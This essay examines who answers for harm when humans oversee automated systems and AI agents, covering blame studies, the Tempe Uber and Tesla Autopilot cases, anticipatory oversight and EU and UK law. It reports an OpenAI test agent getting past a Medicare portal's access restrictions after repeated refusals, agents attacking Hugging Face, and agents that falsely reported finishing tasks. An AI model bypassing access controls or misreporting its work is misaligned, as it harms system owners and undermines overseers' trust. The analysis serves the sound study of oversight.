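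The experiment doesn't test the situation in which a human overseer would be most valuable, when the system greys out the right action but the overseer can still choose it. The system was never wrong in the first nine rounds, and nobody could correct it in the tenth. The experiment therefore can't show how many drones an overseer with six options would save from an imperfect system, which a designer would need to know before removing any of those options. The participants were also not drone experts, and no real drones crashed. They rated only themselves, the AI system and its developer, so they could not blame the organisation that had put them in this position.

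### The moral crumple zone

The claims handler who had to sign for a system she could not switch off was in a moral crumple zone, a term the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish explains in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the person inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person absorbs the moral and legal responsibility, which protects the technology and its makers' reputation.

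One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room suggested it had closed. The light showed only that the control system had signalled it to close. Operators then made the accident worse by reducing the flow of emergency cooling water. Early accounts emphasised the operators' mistakes, although the instruments had given them a false picture of the reactor.

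Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they rarely did. One of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The crash illustrates Bainbridge's irony, because the automation had taken over the routine flying that would have kept the pilots in practice and then returned control to them in an emergency.

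Elish's concept describes where blame goes. It doesn't show that the blame is undeserved, because the person closest to the machine may also have done something wrong. Whether she deserves blame depends on what she could have known and done, and on what other people had decided before her shift began. She may be at fault and still receive blame that someone else deserves.

### How people divide blame

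Experiments on automated cars have tested whether people blame the human too much. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. A primary driver controlled the car and a secondary driver could override the primary driver. Either could be a human or a machine. In some cases the primary driver was steering safely and the secondary driver wrongly intervened, so only the secondary driver made a mistake. In others the primary driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to intervene, so both made mistakes.

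When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have. Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, concluded in a statement the Max Planck Institute for Human Development published as *Semi-Autonomous Cars* that the public, and perhaps the courts, would tend to absolve carmakers. He suggested that regulators might have to correct this.

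A later experiment by Niek Beckers and colleagues, described by The Psychologist, looked more closely at the human driver. The 250 participants each read one of five versions of a story in which a car's partial automation failed without warning and the driver had to take over. Depending on the version, the driver was attentive, looking at the news on a display, lost in thought about dinner, or distracted in some other way. Participants rated on 100-point scales how much they blamed the driver, the vehicle and the manufacturer, and how aware the driver was of the need to take over. They blamed the driver most, even though they recognised that the automation made it harder for him to avoid the crash, which is close to what Elish describes.

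However, other studies have found that people judge machines more harshly than humans. In experiments reported in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021), participants blamed machine drivers more than human ones across a range of situations, and blamed both more for mistakes in simple situations than in complex ones. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* cites one study in which people held an autonomous vehicle less responsible than a human driver for an equally serious accident, and another in which they judged a crash more harshly when automation caused it.

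These findings may be compatible. Someone can think a self-driving car should drive better than a human and judge it severely when it crashes unsupervised, but still think that a human supervising the car should prevent it from crashing. An overseer would then be worse off than either a passenger or an ordinary driver, because people expect her to make up for the machine's mistakes as well as avoid her own.

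*Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) reviews research in which people assigned some responsibility to occupants of fully automated vehicles who had no direct control, partly because they thought the occupants should have foreseen the harm. It also describes a study in which participants held manufacturers and the government more responsible when an autonomous vehicle caused a crash than when a human driver did, so people don't always blame manufacturers less when a machine is driving. All these participants were judging short stories, however, without lawyers to challenge their first impressions or evidence about how the company had behaved.

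### The crash in Tempe

The fullest evidence about a company's behaviour comes from the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates the causes of accidents in the United States but does not decide who is legally at fault, published its report in November 2019.

The investigators found that the probable cause was that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, failed to watch the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. She spent about a third of the trip looking down. Just before the crash, she looked down for about five seconds, and she looked up one second before the car hit Herzberg. Investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force. Her lawyers later said that the television show had only been playing in the background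 and that she had been looking at a messaging program Uber used for work. If they were right, she had still stopped watching the road, but Uber had given her a reason to look away.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not predict her path. It had no category for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact but waited another second before acting, because Uber had programmed a delay to prevent false alarms from causing sudden braking. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking while Uber's own system was driving.

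These design choices made the car depend on its human overseer, and Uber had weakened that safeguard too. In autumn 2017 it reduced the number of operators in each test car from two to one. It had cameras pointing at the operators but rarely checked the recordings. The investigators found that Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective supervision of operators and lack of measures against their becoming complacent contributed to the crash, and they traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. They also criticised Arizona for supervising the tests poorly, and mentioned that Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

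Only one of these parties faced criminal charges. In March 2019 a prosecutor announced there was no basis for charging Uber as a company. In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. In July 2023, before any trial, she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a less serious offence, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation without prison.

Vasquez only partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, because she had time to brake or steer and watching the road was her job. She also can't be excused on the grounds that her mind wandered from boredom, because she chose to look at a screen.

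But the research on vigilance makes Uber's conduct harder to excuse. Complacency was a well-known risk of automation long before 2018, yet Uber left Vasquez alone in the car and rarely checked whether she was watching the road. Uber was at fault for this poor supervision, but only Vasquez was held criminally responsible for the crash. Some laws now protect people who use automated cars from prosecution for how the car drives, but a test driver's position is different because she is paid to supervise the car.

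### *Benavides v. Tesla*

Unlike the prosecutors in Arizona, a civil jury can divide fault between a driver and a manufacturer. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at the end of the road and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, 22, who was standing beside the vehicle, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

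McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. Tesla argued that he alone was at fault because he was speeding, had overridden the system and was not looking at the road. McGee accepted some of the blame but testified that he had trusted the car to warn him and brake if something was ahead. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had encouraged this trust through its marketing, had let Autopilot operate on a type of road it was not designed for, and had done too little to make sure drivers paid attention.

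In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found that a defect in the car's design and Tesla's failure to warn drivers properly had contributed to the harm. It assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla, and awarded the following damages.

| Part of the award | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for the victims' losses | Set by the jury | $129 million |
| McGee's share of the compensation | 67% of $129 million | $86.43 million |
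| Tesla's share of the compensation | 33% of $129 million | $42.57 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | Set by the jury | $200 million |
| Total Tesla had to pay | $42.57 million + $200 million | $242.57 million |

McGee did not owe the victims his share under this verdict because they had already settled with him and he was not a defendant. Florida law does not require Tesla to cover his share either. Punitive damages raised what Tesla owed from a third of the victims' total losses to almost twice those losses. Without them, the victims would have had to rely on whatever McGee and his insurer had paid for the rest. When a jury assigns most of the fault to the human supervising a machine, most of the compensation falls to the person least likely to be able to pay it.

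The two sides had also agreed before the trial to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, but they disagreed about what that meant. Tesla said the limit was three times its own share, which would have reduced the punitive damages to about $128 million and its total bill to about $170 million. The victims' lawyers said it was three times the full compensation, or $387 million, which would leave the punitive damages unchanged. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla had said after the verdict that it planned to appeal.

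The jury blamed McGee more than Tesla for a crash that both he and the car failed to avoid, which resembles what Awad and colleagues found. This doesn't show that the jurors were biased, because McGee was speeding with his eyes off the road, and a third of the fault is a substantial share for a company that blamed him entirely. The punitive damages count against Rahwan's prediction that courts would tend to absolve carmakers, although one verdict can't refute it. The jurors heard weeks of evidence about Tesla's decisions, while participants in the experiments read a few sentences about a crash.

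A jury's percentages of fault must add up to 100, so every point it assigns to the driver is one it cannot assign to the manufacturer. Moral responsibility has no fixed total to divide, so Tesla's overselling of its system did not make McGee any less careless.

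## Overseeing AI agents by setting their terms beforehand

Most of the people in these experiments judged one thing at a time, such as a diagnosis, a piece of code or a request for permission. An AI agent that works all day does too much for anyone to judge each action. In September 2026 Baum and colleagues proposed anticipatory oversight, in which an agent's principal does most of her overseeing before the agent acts, by setting its purposes and limits, and afterwards, by inspecting what it did and revising those terms.

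### Why approving every action fails

The main example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. It sorts her messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings, declines unimportant requests and forwards whatever needs her attention. She owes different degrees of confidentiality to the students, collaborators, journalists and administrators who write to her. The agent deals with dozens of items an hour. If it handled 40 and she spent 90 seconds on each, that would take her the whole hour, so she might as well answer the messages herself.

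Even if the research leader had time to review every action, she could approve each one and still miss the harm. Suppose the agent declines one meeting because the slot is full and another because the topic seems minor. Each refusal is sensible, but students tend to ask for supervision at short notice, when journalists and collaborators have already filled the diary, so by the end of the week the agent has mostly turned away students. She would never have agreed to that. Similarly, the agent might have a good reason each time it forwards an unpublished manuscript to a colleague who asks for it, but after half a dozen emails a confidential paper has circulated widely.

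A weekly summary would be quicker to read but would show only what somebody had thought to count. A total of declined meetings would not reveal the problem unless she already knew to count students separately. She therefore has to decide what matters before the agent starts work.

Baum and colleagues explain this with a distinction that Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio drew between proximal and distal reasons. Proximal reasons concern the immediate action, such as braking now, while distal reasons are the plans and values behind it. A self-driving car can brake and merge perfectly but still ignore its driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Anticipatory oversight is meant to make an agent respond to distal reasons and so meet the tracking requirement of meaningful human control.

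### Moving the work to before and after

The engineer Thomas Sheridan divided the work of supervising an automated system into five functions. Baum and colleagues use them to show how supervision changes when the system is an AI agent.

| Function | When | What the research leader does |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Before the agent acts | Decides what it should do with her correspondence, and how |
| Teach | Before | Configures and prompts it accordingly |
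| Monitor | While it acts | Watches for deviations and failures |
| Intervene | While it acts | Corrects or stops it |
| Learn | After | Uses what happened to improve the next round |

The more a supervisor automates, the less she can monitor without losing the benefit of automation, and people are bad at monitoring anyway. More of her supervision must therefore be planning, teaching and learning. She still intervenes, but mainly when the agent reaches a point where she has told it to stop and ask.

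Good managers already set terms before they delegate. In Peter Drucker's account, they set goals and constraints for a complex task, leave the subordinate to do the work, and assess the results. But a human secretary also learns her employer's priorities by working in the office, and her employer can ask whether she understands why supervision matters. An agent doesn't absorb an organisation's habits in this way, and talking to it may not change how it behaves next time. A research leader who delegates to an agent therefore has to write down what a good secretary would have picked up, which is hard because she may never have put much of it into words.

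### What the agenda contains

Baum and colleagues call the written terms a "normative agenda". It has four kinds of content, which might look like this for the correspondence agent.

| Content | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | What the agent should pursue, and which purpose comes first in a conflict | Keep the diary workable, but put supervision before interviews |
| Limits of authority | Which actions, tools, data and people are within its scope | Never accept a contract or send a student's marks to anyone |
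| Considerations | The values and commitments it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case | Collaborators trust the group with unpublished work |
| Triggers for escalation | When it must stop and hand the matter to a person | Ask before refusing the same student twice |

Some of these terms come from the research leader's existing roles. Her university's confidentiality rules apply to her as an employee, and her duty to mentor applies to her as a supervisor. Her roles can also conflict, for example when a student needs urgent help on the day a report is due to the funder. For such cases, she has to state in the agenda which comes first or tell the agent to ask.

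Baum and colleagues want the agenda to allow exceptions rather than be a closed list of rules, because further facts can change what a reason supports. For example, an agent that normally declines unsolicited media requests should reconsider if the journalist turns out to be a long-standing collaborator. The research leader therefore depends on the agent to notice which facts matter in an inbox full of irrelevant detail. Baum and colleagues cite research by Kilov and colleagues, which found that language models handle tidy ethical puzzles well but struggle to separate morally relevant features from irrelevant detail.

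For the gravest harms, a hard limit therefore seems safer than a consideration for the agent to weigh. Baum and colleagues allow for such limits. They expect a deployment to combine training that makes the agent respond to the agenda, restrictions inside its decision process that block certain choices, and outside software that can cut off its access or raise an alarm. Some such mechanism is needed because the agenda itself only records what the principal wanted.

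### Specifying, running and inspecting

The research leader specifies the agenda, perhaps after trying a draft on simulated correspondence, and the agent runs under it. She then inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda. This cycle repeats, and the agenda should improve with every round.

Inspection can reveal commitments that she never wrote down. She may discover how much she cares about supervision only when she sees how many students the agent has refused. Inspection can also reveal cases that the agenda left open, and it gives the people affected a chance to object. Some inspections are quick, such as looking through the day's messages each evening, while others are rarer and broader, such as searching for patterns every few months or rewriting the agenda completely when she changes jobs.

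The cycle makes three demands on the system:

1. **Articulability.** The research leader must be able to express her reasons and their exceptions in a form that the system preserves, without reducing them to a fixed list.
2. **Inspectability.** The system must keep enough information to compare the agent's conduct with the agenda, across many actions as well as one at a time. A person must also be able to cope with it. A million machine-readable justifications would fail this demand even if every one were correct.
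3. **Modifiability.** Her revisions must reach the agent reliably and soon enough to affect what she inspects next. A system that needed complete retraining whenever she changed her mind would fail.

Baum and colleagues think present agents probably don't meet these demands, and they regard this as a reason to defer high-risk deployments. They cite a study by Shapira and colleagues that recorded eleven kinds of failure in working agents. Some of the agents reported that they had completed a task when they had not. This is a serious problem for inspection, because an agent's own account of its day may be false. A research leader needs a record from the mail server or other software that the agent can't alter.

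Each demand also supports a feature of strict answerability. The research leader can state her reasons, so other people can ask her for them. The record is open to those with a right to object, such as the neglected student, so she owes her answer to particular people. She can keep revising the agenda, so she has a continuing chance to take precautions, and Baum and colleagues think this chance makes her answerable even without fault. This last connection is the weakest, because revision deals with problems that inspection has revealed, whereas strict answerability matters most for harm that nobody could have foreseen. The conclusion that she is answerable without fault therefore has to rest on Kiener's general argument about precautions, which would support it even if the agenda were difficult to change.

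### Whether the principal owes anything more

Baum and colleagues make a further claim about responsibility. They think anticipatory oversight is more than a useful tool for meeting a duty, because practising it is what meeting the duty consists in. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person's role gives her a duty to guard against certain harms, as a driver must guard against collisions.
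2. The agenda sets out the reasons that the principal's roles give her, so anticipatory oversight is grounded in roles too.
3. When she deploys an agent, guarding against those harms consists in specifying, monitoring and refining the conditions under which it acts. She doesn't have to do anything further.
4. Therefore, by practising anticipatory oversight she discharges her role-based duty.

If this is right, responsibility for failures of oversight doesn't have to be worked out separately from the design of the oversight system. A principal's responsibility for a harm then depends on whether the agenda was adequate to her role and whether she inspected and revised it as carefully as the risks required, even if she neither foresaw nor controlled the particular message.

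The first premise is close to Duff's view and fairly uncontroversial. The second fits a research leader better than someone whose agent books her flights, since the traveler's duty not to harm strangers doesn't seem to come from any special role. The third is the most doubtful.

Baum and colleagues qualify the third premise. A token effort doesn't count as anticipatory oversight, and if nobody can properly oversee an agent, the principal has a duty to wait before deploying it. The premise also covers only what the principal owes in her role, so the provider and her employer still have their own duties.

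Even with these qualifications, the premise seems false. Suppose the agent sends a manuscript to the wrong person and the research leader finds out an hour later. She should warn its author and ask the recipient to delete it. Both steps are part of protecting confidential work, though neither changes the conditions under which the agent acts. She could also tell her students to knock on her door if the agent refuses them a meeting, which would guard against neglecting them without altering the agent.

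If Baum and colleagues counted these steps as part of anticipatory oversight, the premise would be true only because anything that reduced the harm would count, and the principal could no longer use it to decide what to do. If they counted warning the author as part of answering for the harm afterwards, that wouldn't explain the advice to students, or why the principal should contact the recipient before anyone has asked her for an explanation. It would be more plausible to claim only that setting and revising the agenda is the main way to guard against harm by an agent. A good agenda would then be strong evidence, but not proof, that the principal had met her duty.

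### The misdirected manuscript

The cycle also helps identify who should be held responsible when something goes wrong. Suppose the correspondence agent sends a collaborator's unpublished manuscript to a journalist. Baum and colleagues distinguish four types of failure and a fifth case in which nothing failed.

| Type of failure | What happened | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The research leader never told the agent that unpublished work was confidential | The research leader |
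| Translation | She told it, but the system turned her instruction into something the agent couldn't use | The provider |
| Compliance | The agent had a usable instruction and sent the manuscript anyway | The provider |
| Inspection | The agent had made similar mistakes before, and nobody had noticed | The research leader if she didn't read the record, or the provider if the record was unreadable |
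| None | The agenda was reasonable and she inspected carefully, but the harm happened anyway | The research leader, without blame |

The research leader may be to blame for a failure of specification or inspection if she did less than others could reasonably expect. More than one party may have to answer for the same email. The collaborator can start by asking the research leader, who can tell him what she instructed the agent to do.

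It will often be hard to tell whether an instruction was poorly specified or the agent failed to comply with it. Suppose the agenda tells the agent not to share unpublished work outside the group without a good reason, and the journalist says he is writing about the paper and has a deadline tonight. The agent treats this as a good reason. The provider will say the instruction was vague, and the research leader will say any competent secretary would have understood it. Such disputes will be common if agendas contain flexible reasons, as Baum and colleagues want. It seems fair to hold the provider responsible when an ordinary reader would have understood the instruction, at least if the provider sold the agent as able to follow ordinary language.

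### Paperwork, luck and effort

An organisation could keep perfect agendas and inspection records without influencing what its agents do. Baum and colleagues accept this danger, but reply that a genuine agenda gives reasons, that genuine inspection looks for patterns across many actions, and that the principal remains answerable regardless of the paperwork. They claim only that this makes a pretence easier to recognise. Somebody still has to check, and Uber rarely reviewed the recordings of its own test drivers. An organisation could track how often inspection leads to a revision. If a year of inspections has changed nothing, either the agent has performed unusually well or nobody is reading the records.

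Another objection is that it would be unfair to treat bad luck as negligence. Two research leaders might write equally careful agendas, but only one happens to cover the case that arises. Baum and colleagues reply that both are answerable for what their agents do, and that luck affects only what kind of answer each can give. A leader who could not reasonably have anticipated the case has an excuse. This is a good reply, but it relies on people judging the agenda without hindsight. The majority that acquitted Bemba thought the judges who convicted him had found this difficult.

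The cycle is also a lot of work for the research leader, who deployed the agent to save time but must now read its records and keep revising its terms. Baum and colleagues concede that a principal without support will fail even if the technology is sound. They want tools that reduce the work and employers who allow time for it. Her employer may also dictate parts of the agenda that she would have written differently. The student and the collaborator need support too, since they can't challenge the agent's conduct without a recognised right to do so and the means to exercise it.

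Whether people are good at this kind of oversight is an open question. Participants in Yan's experiment were no stricter when they set standing rules beforehand, but the experiment covered only one imaginary day, so it could not test whether people improve their rules after inspecting the results.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI had an agent research public spending on medicines in Australia in an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next, using emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health statistics agency. It then got around the restrictions on a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files.

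Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records, and that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described the impact as relatively minor. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer" when the portal repeatedly refused it.

A refusal like this is an obvious trigger for escalation because it is easy to detect, and software outside the agent could have paused the run and called a person. This was a failure of specification if nobody at OpenAI had told the agent to stop when a site refused it access, and a failure of translation or compliance if somebody had. OpenAI has to answer in either case because it set the task and built the agent. Its statement that its models "took actions we did not intend" is a weak answer, since few principals intend the harm their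 agents do. Which limits OpenAI set and why they didn't work matter more than what it intended.

OpenAI also took a long time to discover the incident, and longer to report it.

| Date in Australia, 2026 | What happened | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens the files | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 83 |
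| 11 September | Services Australia's staff first see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

The first 54 days show how inspection can fail. OpenAI found the incident while reviewing billions of test and training runs, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. By October, the company was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data with help from its own AI models, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. No person could read that much, so anyone who inspects agents on this scale sees mostly what other AI systems have selected, and the quality of the inspection depends on how well those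 systems select.

OpenAI then waited about another month before it contacted Services Australia. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents* reports that OpenAI attributed this delay to "validating and investigating the facts". It emailed a public address for reporting security flaws, which staff checked once a day. The government was slow too, taking nine days to get the news to the prime minister's office. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese also wanted investigators to find out why the government's own systems had not detected the breach.

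OpenAI apologised in late September and announced an Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney in October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company's response "was not good enough". He explained that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but had learned that it was better to warn people even with partial information. He agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

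The delay is the best evidence that a principal owes something beyond anticipatory oversight. OpenAI might have prevented a repeat by revising the agent's terms in August, but Services Australia would still have had a weakness it didn't know about. Answerability as Baum and colleagues describe it doesn't solve this problem either, because it depends on someone demanding a justification, and nobody in the Australian government could demand one for an incident they had never heard of. The principal must therefore have a duty to report harm without being asked. She could decide in advance whom to tell and how quickly, but that would instruct people rather than the agent.

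Kwon also told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, and that an alarm sounds if they use the internet in an unexpected way. He said this was why OpenAI could notify the New South Wales government within 48 hours of another case of improper access, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026). This supports Baum and colleagues' view that anticipatory oversight should add to real-time oversight rather than replace it. Such an alarm alerts a person only when something unusual happens.

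On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review, but the government did not release the review's report or findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). One recommendation is to consider compulsory reporting of AI incidents within a fixed time. Another is to consider a new offence that could apply to developers who fail to take reasonable measures to prevent harm by their models, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. Such an offence would punish a failure of supervision, so prosecutors would not have to show that the agent itself had committed a crime.

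It is unclear whether OpenAI broke any existing law. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties after Medicare* says the agent broke none, whereas Arab 48's *اختراق نفّذه وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يدفع أستراليا إلى تشديد قواعد السلامة* (2026), citing the Associated Press, says this is unclear. The federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, so their inaction doesn't show that the access was lawful.

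### When the principal is an organisation

Baum and colleagues limit their account to a single person who supervises one or more agents, so they do not claim that it covers a company such as OpenAI. They exclude cases where the principal is an institution, where several people share the oversight, or where agents negotiate with one another, because their analysis of responsibility does not easily extend to those cases.

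In the Medicare case, the research leader writes the agenda, reads the record and decides whom to warn. But in a large company, one team may set an agent's task, another restrict its access, a third review its records, and executives decide when to tell outsiders. A team can do its own part well without knowing that another has left something undone.

One remedy is to put a named person in charge. The Australian government's guidance *Defending against AI enabled cyber attacks* advises organisations to appoint an executive who is accountable for the risks from their own use of AI. Outsiders would then know whom to ask. But the appointment makes the executive responsible only if they can see the records, understand them and stop the agents. Otherwise, the company has created another moral crumple zone.

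Cases with several agents are even harder. Suppose the research leader lets her agent send manuscripts to co-authors, and one co-author lets his agent share whatever he receives with his laboratory. Both instructions are reasonable and both agents follow them, but a confidential manuscript reaches twenty people. The research leader could read her agent's entire record without finding a mistake. Baum and colleagues suggest that principals might share agendas and inspect at several levels, but they don't develop the idea.

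## Laws that name a responsible person

Several people or teams often share oversight of an AI system, so some laws create a role that a particular person must fill. These laws can be compared by whom they name, how that person enters the role, what capacities she must have, what she must do, and what protects her when the system is at fault.

### Europe's competent overseer

Under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, the provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it, and the deployer must assign suitable people to do so. High-risk systems include those that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness, and some components of regulated products such as medical devices.

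*Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires the provider to enable the overseer to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. The overseer must also be able to disregard the output and stop the system, according to the myctrl.tools compliance guide *Art. 14 Human Oversight*. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a watch list, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match before the deployer acts on it.

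These abilities match two of Sterz and colleagues' capacity conditions fairly well. Understanding and interpreting the system gives the overseer knowledge, and being able to disregard or stop it gives her causal power. Self-control gets much less attention. Article 14 requires only that she remain aware of automation bias, but people who know about the bias still accept wrong answers.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The pharmacist with 96 seconds for each prescription could argue that "support" includes a manageable workload, and a sensible regulator would agree, but the article doesn't mention time or give a figure that either could rely on. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a serious enough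 risk, and report serious incidents immediately. It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, though these may not show what the overseer saw.

A company can also appear to comply without doing so. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug*, an article for privacy professionals, reports that teams assume an organisational chart satisfies Article 26. A chart can show that someone has authority, but not that she is competent or supported.

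### Whether the overseer becomes liable

The Act gives these duties to the provider and the deployer, not to the overseer. SpringLex's *Article 14 Human oversight* quotes the definition of a deployer, which is a person or body using an AI system "under its authority", except for personal, non-professional purposes. A bank employee who checks loan decisions works under the bank's authority, so the bank is the deployer. If the bank gave her no training, it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. A doctor who runs her own practice may be both deployer and overseer, in which case she holds the duties herself.

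The employee still has no immunity. Her employer can discipline her, and someone she harmed can sue her for negligence if national law allows it. The Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability directive in 2025, so national courts will have to decide how the Act affects such claims. If her employer breached Article 26, that should help her, because it is evidence that she lacked the means to prevent the harm. But if her employer trained her, gave her authority and kept her workload reasonable, its records would show that she could have done better. That seems fair, although she will depend on her employer to produce those records.

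None of these high-risk duties applies in December 2026. They were due to start on 2 August, but the National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, entered into force six days earlier. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the regulation postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products.

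A weaker duty on AI literacy already applies, and it covers all AI systems. Under the amended Article 4, published on EUR-Lex, providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level of it. A company could comply by running a course that some of its overseers don't understand. Article 26 will require more, because a person who hasn't learned how the system works lacks the necessary competence, no matter how many courses she has taken.

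It is also unclear how well Article 14 fits AI agents. It requires that people can effectively oversee AI systems "during the period in which they are in use" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). Baum and colleagues point out that the models of oversight behind such rules assume identifiable moments when a person can step in, and that these are rare with agents. They think anticipatory oversight arguably satisfies Article 14 anyway, because somebody specifies the agent's task and limits at the start of each run. This reading is reasonable if the principal sets limits, reads the records and can still stop the agent, but hard to justify if the principal set the limits once and never checked on the agent again.

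Cars are almost entirely outside these articles because the Act leaves motor vehicles and aircraft to their own legislation, and only a few of its provisions apply to them directly (EUR-Lex). The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit Article 14 for some other products if the laws covering them already protect people equally well.

### Britain's user-in-charge

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* calls the person in the driving seat the "user-in-charge" but relieves her of most responsibility for the driving. She has this role when the government has authorised the car's self-driving feature, the feature is on, and she is in a position to control the car but isn't controlling it. She doesn't sign anything or agree to answer for the car. If it runs a red light while driving itself, she commits no offence.

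The government can authorise a car only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone watching the road, ready to intervene. The user-in-charge therefore doesn't have to monitor the driving as the safety driver in Tempe was supposed to, a task people are known to do badly. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, a call for evidence from December 2025, explains that she must be awake, sober, licensed and in the driving seat, but needn't keep her eyes on the road. She may watch something on the car's built-in screen, which will switch off if she has to take over, but she may not use her phone.

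The Act treats her as the driver for other purposes, so she can still commit an offence by being drunk. But it states that this does not make the car's behaviour hers, whereas vicarious responsibility would hold her responsible for it.

She loses her immunity if she leaves the car parked illegally, doesn't pay a toll, or deliberately tampers with the car so that the feature works where it shouldn't. She also commits an offence if it would have been obvious to a careful user, when the feature came on, that the car was in a dangerous condition, for example because a tyre was in shreds. If someone dies as a result, the maximum sentence is life imprisonment. These exceptions are easier to defend than blaming her for the software, because they concern things she can check or control.

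### The request to take over

The most important limit on her immunity is the "transition demand", a signal that she must take control by the end of a set period. Her immunity normally lasts until that period ends. After that, she is responsible for the driving even if she ignored the demand and has not taken control.

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to protect her with rules about the demand. As far as reasonably practicable, these must ensure that:

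1. Anyone who could legally be the user-in-charge, including a disabled person, can perceive the demand.
2. The period is long enough for her to prepare and take control.
3. The car keeps driving safely and legally throughout it.
4. A second signal tells her when it has ended.
5. The car deals safely with her failure to take over.

The fifth rule matters because she might have fainted. If the car breaches it and somebody dies, she can regain her immunity by producing enough evidence to raise the issue, unless prosecutors then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

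The Act doesn't specify how long the period should be. A United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping sets a minimum of ten seconds, which the Department for Transport calls a de facto international benchmark. A newer draft UN regulation would leave the manufacturer to justify the length. The department's *Automated vehicles statement of safety principles consultation*, which covers Britain's draft safety principles, leaves the return of control to later rules. The omission is serious because the length determines when a person on trial for causing a death had a duty to act.

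Nobody in Britain is yet a user-in-charge, because the government can't authorise any vehicle until Parliament approves its statement of safety principles. In October 2026 the government was still analysing responses to its draft, according to *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, by the trade association techUK. techUK expected consultation on the remaining rules around the turn of the year. In *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, the law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027. Rules on permits for automated passenger services already took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026 enter into force*.

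### Vehicles with no user-in-charge

The Act makes an "authorised self-driving entity", usually a company, responsible for a self-driving car's safety. The entity must be competent, of good repute, and financially sound. If no one in the vehicle can take over, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey and has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. Using a vehicle with neither a driver nor a licensed operator is an offence.

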